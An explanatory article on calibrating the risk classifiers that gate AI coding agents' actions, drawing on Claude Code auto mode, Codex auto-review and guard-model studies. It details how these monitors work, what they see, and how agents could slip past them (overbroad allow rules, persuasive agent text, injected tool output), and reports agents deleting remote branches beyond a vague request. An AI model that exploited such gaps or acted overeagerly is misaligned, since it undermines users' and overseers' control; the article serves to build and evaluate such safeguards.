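# Calibrating the risk classifiers of AI agent approval systems against logged human decisions

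## How agent approval systems work and what they record

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by running commands, editing files, fetching web pages and calling other services. Some of these actions can destroy data, leak secrets or alter systems that other people depend on. Agent products therefore commonly have an approval gate, which holds a proposed action until a person or a program allows or blocks it. In the simplest arrangement, the person who set the task decides every request. Increasingly, products instead use a risk classifier, a model or program that judges how likely the action is to be harmful or unauthorised.

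Some classifiers give each action a risk score, a number between 0 and 1 that represents the probability of harm. If the scores are well calibrated, about one in ten actions with a score of 0.1 turns out to be harmful. The system's own log is a natural place to check this, because it may record both the classifier's verdict and a person's decision on the same action. Comparing the two can also help in choosing the threshold, the score at or above which the system blocks an action or sends it to a person. Whether a log is suitable for either purpose depends on what the system stores and what question the person was answering when they approved or rejected the action.

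### One action, from request to log

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case, adapted from the company's internal incident log, in which a user asked a coding agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in Git, the version-tracking system most programmers use. Local branches are stored on the user's machine, and remote branches are on a server shared with colleagues. The agent listed the remote branches, built a pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete them.

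In a gate with all the usual parts, fixed rules check this command first. They match an action against patterns that the vendor, an organisation or the user has written, and they give the same answer every time. Listing branches changes nothing, so a typical rule set allows it immediately. Git deletes remote branches with "git push", which also uploads ordinary work, so a user who has told the system always to allow commands beginning with "git push" has also allowed the deletion, probably without meaning to.

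If no rule matches, the command goes to the classifier together with the user's request and part of the session so far. If the classifier scores the command 0.4, a system with a threshold of 0.3 stops the deletion or asks a person, while one with a threshold of 0.5 lets the command run and delete the branches. If the system asks a person, they read or skim the command and approve or deny it. The system then writes an entry to the log.

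Anthropic thinks a gate should stop this command because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the local branches.

### Two designs in use

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. In manual mode, it asks the user before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network, and users accept 93% of those prompts. In auto mode, a classifier decides instead of the user. Willison (2026) reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that auto mode became the default for new sessions on most plans in August 2026. The current documentation lists it as the default for terminal and editor sessions on every plan.

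Most actions in auto mode never reach the classifier. A fixed allowlist covers tools that cannot change anything, such as file reads and text searches, and users can add to it with their own rules. Edits inside the project folder also pass, because the user can review them later through version control. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web fetches, calls to outside services, and file operations elsewhere on the machine. When a session enters auto mode, Claude Code suspends rules that grant blanket permission to run code, because they would let the most potentially damaging commands bypass the classifier.

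The classifier is a separate language model that works in two stages. The first is a fast filter that answers with a single word, yes for block or no for allow, and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. The second stage runs only if the filter answers yes. The model then takes the same input again and reasons in writing before deciding, which clears many of the false alarms. The input consists of the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to allow an action, and removes tool output because it could contain hostile instructions planted in a file or web page. The classifier therefore lacks some information. In the branch case, it receives the request and the delete command but not the list of branches that Git returned. After a block, the agent receives a reason and looks for a safer route. According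 to Anthropic's documentation, the system goes back to asking the user for approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works inside a sandbox, where the operating system limits where it may write and whether it may use the network. Actions within those limits run without review. To go beyond them, the agent must request approval, and under OpenAI's *Auto-review* a second agent answers the request in place of the user. Under the default settings in OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, deleting remote branches would require review because the sandbox has no network access. Deleting a local branch would also require review because the sandbox makes the folder where Git keeps its records read-only. Whether an action is reviewed therefore depends on what it needs to access, regardless of its risk.

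*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the reviewer is a separate agent because training has optimised the main agent to finish the user's task, which creates pressure to treat limits on its actions as obstacles. The reviewer only decides whether one proposed action should run. It uses more evidence than Anthropic's classifier does: the user's messages, the agent's visible messages, relevant commands and their output, and occasionally a read-only check it runs itself. More context may not help, though. When Anthropic's engineers added the agent's messages and tool output to their classifier's input, the classifier performed worse on their test set of overeager actions.

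In an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which denied seven. After four of those denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

Other designs leave the final decision on some actions to a person. The guidance in AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* sorts actions by impact and reversibility into those that run freely, those that run while an operator is notified, and those that need explicit approval. An automatic filter removes plain policy violations before they reach a reviewer. The classifier in Strands Agents' *strands.vended_interventions.hitl.classifier*, a component for building agents, decides only whether a command needs human approval. It returns "ask" where auto mode would return "block",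 which matters for calibration because an "ask" produces a human decision, whereas a "block" usually doesn't.

### Which outputs can be calibrated

Auto mode's documented output is a yes or no, without a probability. One can count how often such answers are wrong but can't check their calibration, because there is no predicted probability to compare with the observed frequency. The threshold is implicit in the wording of an instruction, so to make the filter stricter or laxer, Anthropic has to rewrite the instruction and rerun the classifier on old cases to see what changed. If the log had kept a score for each case, Anthropic could calculate the effect of any other threshold from those scores.

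The fast filter could in principle supply such a score. A language model produces each word by assigning probabilities to all the candidates, so a system could store the probability the model gave to "yes". The reasoning stage is less convenient because the model writes out an argument for its answer before giving it, and the probability of the final word depends heavily on that argument.

Auto-review falls between the two. Its entries can carry a risk level (low, medium, high or critical) and an assessment of whether the user authorised the action. Under the policy OpenAI describes, low-risk and medium-risk actions can proceed where policy permits, high-risk actions need sufficient authorisation and no rule against them, and critical actions are denied. Because the levels are ordered, an analyst can test their discrimination, meaning whether harmful actions tend to rank above harmless ones.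 The analyst could also measure how often actions labelled "high" turn out to be harmful and attach that frequency to the label. In an earlier version, the code change *Add guardian approval MVP (#13692)*, which survives in a mirror of the Codex repository, had the reviewer return a numeric risk score and approve actions automatically only if they scored below 80. The code change doesn't establish that 80% of actions scored 80 were harmful, which would require comparing scores with outcomes.

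### What the audit record holds

An audit record is the stored entry for one action. For calibration, it needs at least the action with enough context to judge it, any score, the verdict, any human decision, and room for whatever people find out later. Ordinary security logs cover little of this. OpenAI (2026), describing how it runs Codex internally, observes that these logs show which process started or which file changed, but the defender has to work out why. Codex can therefore also export the user's prompts, approval decisions, tool results and network decisions.

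Even a log built for agents can leave out a lot, as Claude Code's exported telemetry shows. Anthropic documents the telemetry field by field. It includes an event for each permission decision, with the time, the tool, an identifier for the call, "accept" or "reject", and a source. The event omits the command itself unless an administrator turns that on, and it has no field for a risk score. The source distinguishes a user who chose "No" from one who dismissed the prompt without answering, though both count as rejections. No source value names the classifier. The value "config" covers decisions that follow from the active permission mode, from allow and deny rules, and from tools that are inherently safe, without distinguishing among them. The classifier's approvals are presumably recorded as "config" too. If so, an analyst with only this event could not tell whether the classifier or an allow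 rule had approved a branch deletion.

Log entries with both a classifier verdict and a human decision are scarce, because the classifier is meant to reduce how often people are asked to approve actions. An entry has both when the system runs the classifier in shadow mode, storing its verdict while a person decides without seeing it, or when a person reverses a block. Codex users, for example, can select a recent denial and approve that exact action for one retry. The classifier can allow or block an action and the person can approve or deny it, so there are four possible combinations.

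| | Person approves | Person denies |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier allows | Both would let the branches go. A shared mistake shows up only if someone later misses a branch. | Possible miss by the classifier, or an overcautious person. |
| Classifier blocks | Possible false alarm, or a person who approved without reading. | Both would stop the deletion. Nobody learns whether it would have done harm. |

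The two cells where the classifier and the human disagree deserve the closest attention. An action either was harmful or unauthorised or it was not, so exactly one of the two answers is right, and investigating the disagreement can show which one is wrong. Each of the thousands of routine commands on which they agree provides much less information, although both can be wrong about the same command.

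When the classifier and the user disagree, the log entry does not show which of them was wrong. Trębacz and colleagues point out that people approve commands they do not fully understand, because they lack expertise or are tired. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but then treated something the user had said as consent to an action it did not cover. A classifier can also block routine work because it lacks information about which servers belong to the user's company. If the classifier blocked the branch deletion and the user approved it, the user may have known that every branch on the list was obsolete, or may have pressed a key out of habit, and the log entry would look the same. Someone therefore has to review the action and assign a harm label, which is the best available judgement of whether the action was harmful or unauthorised.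 Anthropic's test set of real overeager actions, drawn from sessions in which an employee had denied the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, contains only 52 cases.

### The basic error rates

With harm labels in hand, four fractions describe how a classifier performs at a given threshold:

- Base rate: harmful actions ÷ all actions.
- Miss rate, or false-negative rate: harmful actions that the classifier allowed ÷ all harmful actions.
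- False alarm rate, or false-positive rate: harmless actions that it blocked ÷ all harmless actions.
- False omission rate: harmful actions that it allowed ÷ all actions that it allowed.

The miss rate and the false omission rate are easy to confuse because they have the same numerator, the number of harmful actions the classifier allowed. Suppose 10,000 actions reach a classifier and 100 are harmful, a base rate of 1%. The classifier blocks 80 of the harmful actions and 99 of the 9,900 harmless ones. It missed 20 of the 100 harmful actions, so its miss rate is 20%, and its false alarm rate is 1%. It allowed 9,821 actions, 20 of them harmful, so its false omission rate is about 0.2%. A security team worried about attacks will look at the miss rate, but a user who wants to know how far to trust an action that has just gone through needs the false omission rate.

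The base rate links the two. Writing π for the base rate, m for the miss rate and f for the false alarm rate,

false omission rate = mπ ÷ [mπ + (1 − f)(1 − π)].

If harmful actions are ten times rarer, at 0.1%, and the classifier is the same, the false omission rate falls to about 0.02%. But the share of blocked actions that are harmful also falls, from 45% in the original example to about 7%, so users would find that nearly every block was a mistake. Anthropic measured its miss rate and false alarm rate on separate test sets, so calculating a false omission rate from them also requires the base rate of harmful actions.

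These fractions also depend on which actions the denominator includes. In OpenAI's snapshot, seven denials are about 1% of reviewed actions and 0.07% of all actions. If a log mixes rule-approved file reads with classifier decisions, almost any classifier's denial rate will look low.

### Preference, policy and harm

"Harmful or unauthorised" covers two properties, and an action can have one without the other. A record might help to predict what this user would approve, what the organisation's policy permits, or what causes damage. A score calibrated for one of these need not be calibrated for the others.

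Whether the user wanted the branches deleted, whether company policy allowed it, and whether it did any damage are separate questions. The user might have approved the deletion if asked, but the company may forbid anyone to delete other teams' branches. The damage depends on whether any branch held work that existed nowhere else. Deleting leftover copies of finished work could break the policy without hurting anybody, while deleting a colleague's only draft could destroy a week of work even if the user and the policy both allowed it.

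Claude Code's configuration explicitly separates preference from policy. "Hard deny" rules block an action regardless of what the user says, while "soft deny" rules can be cleared if the user describes the exact action. For example, "force-push this branch" authorises a force-push, a command that overwrites a project's shared history, but "clean up the repo" is not specific enough. When a user overrides a denial in Codex, the system similarly sends the retry back to the reviewer, which can refuse again if policy does not let users authorise that class of action.

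A click on "approve" is direct evidence of what the user preferred at that moment, with whatever attention they were paying. It is weaker evidence about whether the action followed policy, which the user may not know, and weaker still about harm, which may not have happened yet. Scores fitted to these decisions estimate the chance that a user will reject an action. That may be the right quantity for a product meant to spare people unwelcome interruptions. But a system meant to prevent data loss needs harm labels, which require someone to check afterward what was lost, such as the work on a deleted branch.

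## How to tell whether risk scores are well calibrated

Once the actions in a log have harm labels, an analyst can check the classifier's scores against them. Let S be the score an action received and Y its harm label, with Y = 1 for an action that was harmful or unauthorised and Y = 0 for any other. The scores are calibrated if, for every value s that the classifier gives,

P(Y = 1 | S = s) = s.

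Calibration is defined for groups of actions. If an agent deletes a set of remote branches, it either destroys someone's work or doesn't, and neither outcome shows that a risk score of 0.2 was wrong. But if the scores are well calibrated, about 100 of 500 actions scored 0.2 should be harmful.

Discrimination depends only on the order of the scores. Halving all of a calibrated classifier's scores leaves the ranking unchanged, but the scores then understate the risk by half. The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful action scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A team can run a gate on ranking alone, by trying thresholds on labelled cases until the error rates are acceptable. It needs calibration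 to read a score of 0.3 as a 30% chance of harm, for instance when deciding whether that chance justifies interrupting someone.

### A worked example

Suppose a classifier has scored 1,000 actions and every one has a correct harm label, although real logs lack labels for many actions and contain wrong labels for others. The classifier gave only three different scores:

| Score | Actions | Harmful | Observed frequency of harm | Gap |
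|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 800 | 8 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 0.30 | 150 | 15 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.80 | 50 | 20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

In total, 43 actions were harmful, a base rate of 4.3%. The ranking is good, with an AUROC of 0.85, and harm is 40 times as common in the top band as in the bottom.

A reliability diagram plots the observed frequency of harm on the vertical axis against the score on the horizontal axis. If a classifier is perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. Here all three points lie below it, so the classifier overstates the risk. Real classifiers give many scores, so the analyst usually sorts the actions into bins by score, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, and plots one point per bin. The diagram should also show how many actions each bin holds. The point at 0.80 is based on only 50 actions, so the 95% confidence interval for its frequency is wide, from about 28%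 to 54%.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number. For a bin with n of the N actions, an average score s and an observed frequency o,

ECE = sum over bins of (n ÷ N) × |s − o|.

In the example, this is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.15 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.082, so the scores are off by about eight percentage points on average.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between score and label, (s − y)², over all actions. It needs no bins, and a lower Brier score is better. A harmful action with a score of 0.80 contributes 0.04 and a harmless one contributes 0.64. The average in the example is 0.0487, which is worse than the 0.0412 that would result from giving every action the base rate, 0.043, as its score.

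It may seem odd that a useful ranking does worse than no ranking at all. Splitting the Brier score into parts explains it. In a band where every action scores s and a fraction o is harmful, the average squared error is o(1 − s)² + (1 − o)s², which rearranges to (s − o)² + o(1 − o). Averaging over the bands and writing π for the base rate gives

Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty,

where

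- reliability is the average of (s − o)², the penalty for scores that differ from the observed frequencies;
- resolution is the average of (o − π)², the credit for separating actions into groups with different frequencies of harm;
- uncertainty is π(1 − π), which depends on the base rate alone.

The example gives 0.01528 − 0.00773 + 0.04115 = 0.0487. The classifier earns some credit for sorting the actions but pays about twice as much for putting the wrong numbers on them. (The split is exact when all scores in a group are equal. With wider bins, small extra terms appear.)

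Log loss is the average penalty across all actions, where a harmful action with score s gets a penalty of −ln(s) and a harmless one gets −ln(1 − s). It differs from the Brier score mainly in how it penalizes confident mistakes. When a harmful action scores 0.01, the squared error is 0.98 and the log penalty is 4.6. If the score drops to 0.0001, the squared error barely changes, because it cannot exceed 1, while the log penalty doubles to 9.2. The extra penalty makes sense in an approval system, because nobody will look at a harmful action with a tiny score. A harmful action with a score of exactly 0 makes the log loss infinite, so analysts usually keep scores slightly away from 0 and 1.

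Replacing the three scores with the frequencies in the table (0.01, 0.10 and 0.40) reduces the reliability term to zero and lowers the Brier score to 0.0334. The order of the actions stays the same, so the AUROC doesn't change.

| Scores | ECE | Brier score | Log loss | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (0.05, 0.30, 0.80) | 0.082 | 0.0487 | 0.184 | 0.85 |
| Base rate for every action (0.043) | 0 | 0.0412 | 0.177 | 0.50 |
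| Recalibrated (0.01, 0.10, 0.40) | 0 | 0.0334 | 0.127 | 0.85 |

Real classifiers can show the same combination of good ranking and poor calibration in a more extreme form. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (Messoudi and Mansar, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.968 and an ECE of 0.474 for one guard model on prompt-injection attempts.

### Three ways to recalibrate

Recalibration corrects each score without changing the classifier. Platt scaling, temperature scaling and isotonic regression all learn the correction from past scores with harm labels, preferably for actions not used to train the classifier. All three methods normally preserve the order of the scores, although isotonic regression can turn different scores into ties. They therefore can't fix a classifier that ranks actions badly.

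Platt scaling assumes that a smooth S-shaped curve will do. It turns each score into log-odds, z = ln[s ÷ (1 − s)], so that 0.5 becomes 0, lower scores become negative and higher ones positive. Then it finds the two numbers a and b that give the lowest log loss on the labelled records when the corrected score is

p = 1 ÷ [1 + exp(−(az + b))].

The number a stretches or squeezes the scores, and b shifts all of them up or down. In the example, the best fit has a ≈ 0.95 and b ≈ −1.62, which turns the scores into 0.012, 0.081 and 0.427. A curve with two adjustable numbers can't pass through all three frequencies exactly, but the Brier score of 0.0335 is almost as low as before. Because Platt scaling estimates only two numbers, it can work with a fairly small set of records, as long as they include both harmful and harmless actions over the range of scores.

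Temperature scaling drops the shift and keeps only one number, the temperature T:

p = 1 ÷ [1 + exp(−z ÷ T)].

Temperature scaling moves every score towards 0.5 if the temperature is above 1, and away from 0.5 if it is below 1. It suits a classifier whose high scores are too high and whose low scores are too low, and it needs even fewer records than Platt scaling. But it can't correct a classifier that overstates risk at every level, because it can't shift all the scores down, and a score above 0.5 always stays above 0.5. In the example, the temperature with the lowest log loss is about 0.72. It improves the large bottom band, from 0.05 to 0.017, but moves the top band from 0.80 to 0.87, further from the true 0.40.

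Isotonic regression assumes only that the curve never goes down. It sorts the labelled records by score, groups records with equal scores, and uses each group's frequency of harm as its provisional corrected score. If a group has a higher frequency than the group with the next-higher score, it merges the two and uses their joint frequency, repeating this until the frequencies never fall as the scores rise. Suppose seven actions, from lowest score to highest, have labels 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, where 1 means harmful. The third action was harmful but the two with the next-higher scores were not, so the three merge, and the corrected scores are 0, 0, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 1, 1. In the three-band example the frequencies already rise, so isotonic regression returns 0.01, 0.10 and 0.40 without merging any bands.

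That freedom requires more data, because the height of each step in the staircase is estimated only from the records on that step. Rare harm is a particular problem, because every action that scores below the lowest-scoring harmful one gets a corrected score of exactly 0, even if harmful actions are missing from that range of the sample only by chance.

An analyst must test any of these corrections on records that were not used to fit it. The recalibrated ECE of zero in the example is not evidence that the correction works, because the corrected scores are the observed frequencies of the same 1,000 actions, and the same procedure would give zero for any three-band classifier. The next 50 actions in the top band could easily include 15 harmful ones, or 25. Fitting the correction on a random half of the log and testing it on the other half can reveal this kind of luck, but not change over time,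 since both halves contain the same users, tools and versions of the agent. To detect change over time, the analyst has to test on later records. For example, a team might fit the correction on June's actions, freeze it, and compare its Brier score and log loss on July's actions with those of the uncorrected scores and of June's base rate. All actions from one session should stay on the same side of the split because they are often near copies of each other. If the team uses July's results to choose between Platt scaling and isotonic regression, it should test the chosen method on August's actions.

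### Where the measures mislead

Expected calibration error (ECE) depends on how the scores are binned. For example, a classifier might score 500 actions 0.01 and another 500 actions 0.09, when 5% of each group is harmful. With bins of width 0.1, all 1,000 actions fall into the lowest bin, where the average score and the frequency of harm are both 0.05, so ECE is zero. With bins of width 0.05, the errors no longer cancel, and ECE is 0.04. This matters for approval gates because most actions are harmless, so most scores should fall into the lowest bin. Bins that hold equal numbers of actions are narrower among these low scores.

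Very fine bins, like small samples, tend to make calibration look worse than it is because each bin holds few actions. If a perfectly calibrated classifier gives 20 actions a score of 0.05, the observed frequency will differ from 0.05 by an average of 0.036 through chance alone. ECE takes absolute values, so these chance differences add up across bins. Two ECE figures are therefore comparable only if they come from similar numbers of actions and the same binning.

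Studies of language models also often compute ECE on a different quantity, the model's confidence that its own verdict is correct. Risk scores of 0.2 and 0.8 then fall in the same bin, because 0.2 counts as 80% confidence in "harmless" and 0.8 as 80% confidence in "harmful". If equal numbers of actions get each score, and 10% of the low-scoring ones and 70% of the high-scoring ones are harmful, the verdicts are right 90% and 70% of the time. The average is 80%, so ECE is zero even though the classifier overstates the risk by ten points in both groups. The right version for a gate with its threshold at 0.3 is ECE computed on the risk score.

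When harm is rare, a classifier can look well calibrated without detecting any of it. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, a classifier that scores every action 0 has an ECE of 0.001, a Brier score of 0.001 and a miss rate of 100%. One safeguard is to report the Brier skill score, which is 1 minus the ratio of the classifier's Brier score to the Brier score from always predicting the base rate. Always predicting the base rate therefore gives a skill score of 0. In the worked example, the original scores have a skill score of −0.18 and the recalibrated ones 0.19.

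Good overall calibration can also hide errors in both directions. Suppose the 150 actions in the middle band, 15 of them harmful, consist of 100 file edits, of which 2 were harmful, and 50 database commands, of which 13 were. After recalibration, the band's score of 0.10 is right on average but too high for file edits (2% harmful) and too low for database commands (26%). The same can happen with user groups. A team that administers servers routinely issues commands that would be alarming from anyone else, so its members' scores may be consistently too high. Checking each tool and group separately can reveal these errors, but each check then has fewer harmful actions to work with. Two harmful file edits, for example, are too few for a reliable estimate of how often file edits are harmful.

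### Getting a score from a language model

One can turn a language model's probability for "yes" (block) into a risk score by dividing it by the combined probability of "yes" and "no", because the model also gives some probability to other words. With 0.06 for "yes" and 0.54 for "no", the score is 0.06 ÷ (0.06 + 0.54) = 0.10. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) score agents' tool calls this way in *Trust No Tool*. They give a model a summary of the tool's past behavior and the agent's proposed call, then compare the model's probabilities for the continuations "low_risk" and "high_risk".

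Reasoning before the verdict can make such scores much less useful. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares two guard models, which are classifiers trained to spot unsafe content, for text and images. The model that outputs only a label had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.3%, which scaling with a single temperature reduced to 1.5%. The model that reasons first gave 99.8% of its scores at 0 or 1, so there were almost no scores in between for a threshold to separate. With the false alarm rate limited to 1%, the reasoning model kept only about a tenth of its recall, the share of harmful items caught.

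Other evidence is less discouraging. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested language models on about 1,400 texts, half of them harmful, from seven content-moderation datasets. A version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to reason had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.109 when Hu read the token probabilities after the reasoning, compared with 0.368 for the ordinary version. The ordinary version had a lot of room for improvement, though, because it flagged 85% of harmless texts.

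Some providers don't reveal token probabilities, and Hu could not obtain them for GPT-5.4 mini. One alternative is to prompt the model for a confidence rating, say from 1 to 10. This rating normally refers to the model's own verdict, so 80% confidence in "block" is a risk score of 0.8, while 80% confidence in "allow" is a risk score of 0.2. Another is to run the model several times with some randomness and use the share of runs that end in "block" as the risk score.

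Hu compared stated confidence, token probability and agreement among five sampled answers on six general-purpose models. Stated confidence was better calibrated than token probability for every model. For Qwen2.5-7B, its ECE was 0.086, against 0.195 for token probability. Token probability was better at singling out mistakes for every model, so it was the better guide to which cases a person should check. Stated confidence took only ten values, which probably left too many ties. Agreement among the five answers singled out mistakes less well than token probability for all six models, and less well than stated confidence for five. Five answers allow only six different scores. At an approval gate where most actions carry a risk near 1%, telling 1% from 3% would take hundreds of runs per action.

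Research on question answering does not settle which method is best. According to *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026), earlier studies disagree about whether stated confidence or token probability is better calibrated, and the result can depend on how the two are compared, even for identical answers. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that a model can be well calibrated on one and badly calibrated on the other. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) summarises broad evaluations which found that models' stated confidence was systematically too high and varied greatly with the prompt's wording. Stated confidence from small models can be nearly useless. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites earlier work in which models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, simply asked for a percentage,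 reported near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time.

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a hybrid method that makes stated confidence less coarse. The model begins its confidence with "0.", and the method reads the probability of each of the ten digits that could follow. Averaging 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, weighted by those probabilities, gives a continuous score. The paper also reports training models to state better-calibrated confidence, then averaging the stated values over repeated runs that agreed on the answer. Training cut the ECE of these averages from 17.6% to 9.7% on familiar kinds of question, and from 30.5% to 18.2% on unfamiliar ones. The ECE on unfamiliar questions after training was therefore still slightly higher than the ECE on familiar questions before it.

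A calibration applies only to one model with one prompt, however the system obtains its score. Hu changed only the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag". In 4 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, the model's errors went from mostly false alarms to mostly misses, or the reverse. Rewording the policy had that effect in only 1 of 12. A vendor that edits its classifier's prompt should not rely on the old recalibration until it has checked that it still holds.

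### What studies of guard models have found

Most published work on the calibration of safety classifiers concerns guard models that judge prompts and replies in a chat. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu et al., 2024) audited nine guard models on twelve benchmarks and found them overconfident. Newer guard models still differ widely. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan et al., 2026) tested 13 on datasets that none of them was tuned to. The table gives averages for six, with ranking measured by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC, higher is better).

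| Guard model | AUPRC | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.941 | 0.138 | 0.113 | 0.48 |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.927 | 0.109 | 0.104 | 0.48 |
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 0.927 | 0.088 | 0.085 | 0.33 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.877 | 0.119 | 0.119 | 0.40 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.873 | 0.095 | 0.098 | 0.47 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 0.841 | 0.127 | 0.127 | 1.69 |

Qwen3Guard is the best of the six at ranking cases by risk but has the highest ECE, while Llama Guard 3 is much worse at ranking but better calibrated. Log loss penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does. Llama Guard 4's Brier score is close to ShieldGemma's, but its log loss is four times as high, which suggests that it made a number of mistakes with near-certainty.

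LLaDA-Guard is Lek and colleagues' own model, so its lead needs independent confirmation. It estimates how probable the text would be if it were unsafe and how probable if it were safe, and uses the difference between the two log-probabilities as the log-odds of harm, whereas the other models predict a verdict word. Its ECE still ranged from 0.019 to 0.160 across datasets, and Qwen3Guard's ranged from 0.032 to 0.269. Datasets differ in roughly the way that tools and user groups differ at a gate, so a single calibration figure for a guard model is weak evidence of how well calibrated it will be on a company's own traffic.

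Hu found that dedicated guard models were better calibrated than general-purpose models, with an average ECE of 0.13 against 0.205 on test data that did not overlap with the guard models' training data. The guard models also raised fewer false alarms, but two of the four missed many harmful texts. Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%, partly because ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm. Among the general-purpose models that Hu ranked, the one with the lowest ECE missed 54% of harmful texts. The models in the study are small and several generations old, so the results are better evidence that a model can have a low ECE and still miss many harmful texts than of how current products perform.

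All six general-purpose models were overconfident. Hu fitted temperatures between 2.7 and 9.0 on half of the texts, which reduced ECE on the other half by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. The correction changed none of the verdicts, but only because each model's verdict was the more probable option, which amounts to a threshold of 0.5. With a threshold of 0.3 and a temperature of 5, an action that scored 0.10 would have passed before the correction but would be stopped after it, because its score would rise to 0.39. Anyone who recalibrates a deployed classifier has to reset its threshold at the same time.

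The balanced test set raises a bigger problem for approval gates. Suppose a classifier is perfectly calibrated on data that is half harmful, and is then used at a gate where 1 action in 100 is harmful. If nothing else differs, the odds of harm at every score are 99 times lower at the gate, so a score of 0.80 corresponds to a real risk of about 4%. LLaDA-Guard's conversion of log-odds into a probability also assumes that safe and unsafe text are equally common. Shifting the log-odds corrects this. Platt scaling can learn the shift from a sample of real traffic, but temperature scaling can't.

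Training can improve calibration directly. *UniGuard* (2026) describes a small guard model trained with an added penalty for miscalibration. The researchers chose a confidence threshold on development data, then applied it to three benchmarks with unfamiliar kinds of input, including benchmarks for agents. The guard decided cases above the threshold by itself and passed the rest to a person or a stronger model. It decided between 73% and 78% of cases by itself, while a version trained without the penalty decided a much smaller share. This suggests that the confidence scores kept more of their meaning on new kinds of input, but a large share of automatic decisions does not alone show that the scores match how often harm occurs.

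### A calibrated score for agents' plans

*NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) calibrated a risk score for agent actions. The system checks an agent's plan, a list of intended tool calls, before any of it runs. Nine fixed rules look for violations such as missing permissions or irreversible steps, and a separate check searches the arguments for passwords and sensitive paths. A logistic regression, a simple statistical model, computes the risk score from nine features of the plan, including its length, its estimated cost and whether it deletes anything. The score plays a limited role in the decision. When there is exactly one critical violation, NEXUS blocks the plan if the score is at least 0.75 and otherwise asks the user. When there are no violations, it asks the user if the score is at least 0.70.

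Hossain and colleagues generated the benchmark's 428 synthetic cases from nine templates. They set aside 60 of the 300 training cases to fit the recalibration and measured the result on 128 test cases. Platt scaling cut ECE from 0.085 to 0.013 and the Brier score from 0.051 to 0.041. Isotonic regression did slightly better on both, with 0.012 and 0.038, but the researchers chose Platt scaling. One of their reasons, that it had the lowest ECE, contradicts their results. They were right, though, that isotonic regression can easily overfit 60 cases.

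A test this small can't support a precise figure. The ECE calculation split 128 plans into 15 bins, fewer than nine per bin on average, so a difference of 0.001 between two methods is meaningless. Of those plans, 103 were unsafe, whereas most plans that reach an approval gate are normally safe, and the results for safe plans depend on only 25 cases. The test cases were also built from the same templates as the training cases, so they resemble the training cases more than next month's traffic would. Hossain and colleagues regard results on such data as upper bounds.

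The reported numbers are also inconsistent. The training, validation and test sets have 300, 63 and 128 cases, which add up to 491, but there are only 428 cases in total. Removing the training cases from that total leaves exactly 128, so the test set may contain the validation set. This would affect the choice of thresholds more than the recalibration, which used only training cases.

A second discrepancy is that the recalibrated score's reported Brier score, 0.041, is too low to match its detection rate. Used alone with a threshold of 0.70, the recalibrated score caught 37.9% of the unsafe test plans, so 64 unsafe plans scored below 0.70. Each of them contributes a squared error of more than 0.09. Even if every other plan had no error, the Brier score would be at least 0.045. Either the two results use different scores or labels, or one of them is wrong.

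## Choosing a threshold from scores and costs

Whether a gate should block an action with a one-in-ten chance of harm depends on what the two possible mistakes cost. Let C_fp be the cost of blocking a harmless action and C_fn the cost of letting a harmful one run. If the probability of harm is p, blocking costs (1 − p) × C_fp on average, because a block is a mistake only when the action is harmless. Allowing costs p × C_fn. Blocking is therefore cheaper when

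p > C_fp ÷ (C_fp + C_fn).

*Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) gives the same derivation and credits it to Elkan. With equal costs, the cutoff is one half. If allowing a harmful action costs 50 times as much as blocking a harmless one, the cutoff is 1 ÷ 51, or about 0.02, so the gate should block even an action that is 97% likely to be harmless. The base rate does not appear in the formula because a calibrated p already reflects it.

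In the three-band example, these costs give the following totals for 1,000 actions:

| Rule | Actions blocked | Harmless actions blocked | Harmful actions allowed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow everything | 0 | 0 | 43 | 2,150 |
| Original scores, cutoff 0.02 | 1,000 | 957 | 0 | 957 |
| Recalibrated scores, cutoff 0.02 | 200 | 165 | 8 | 565 |

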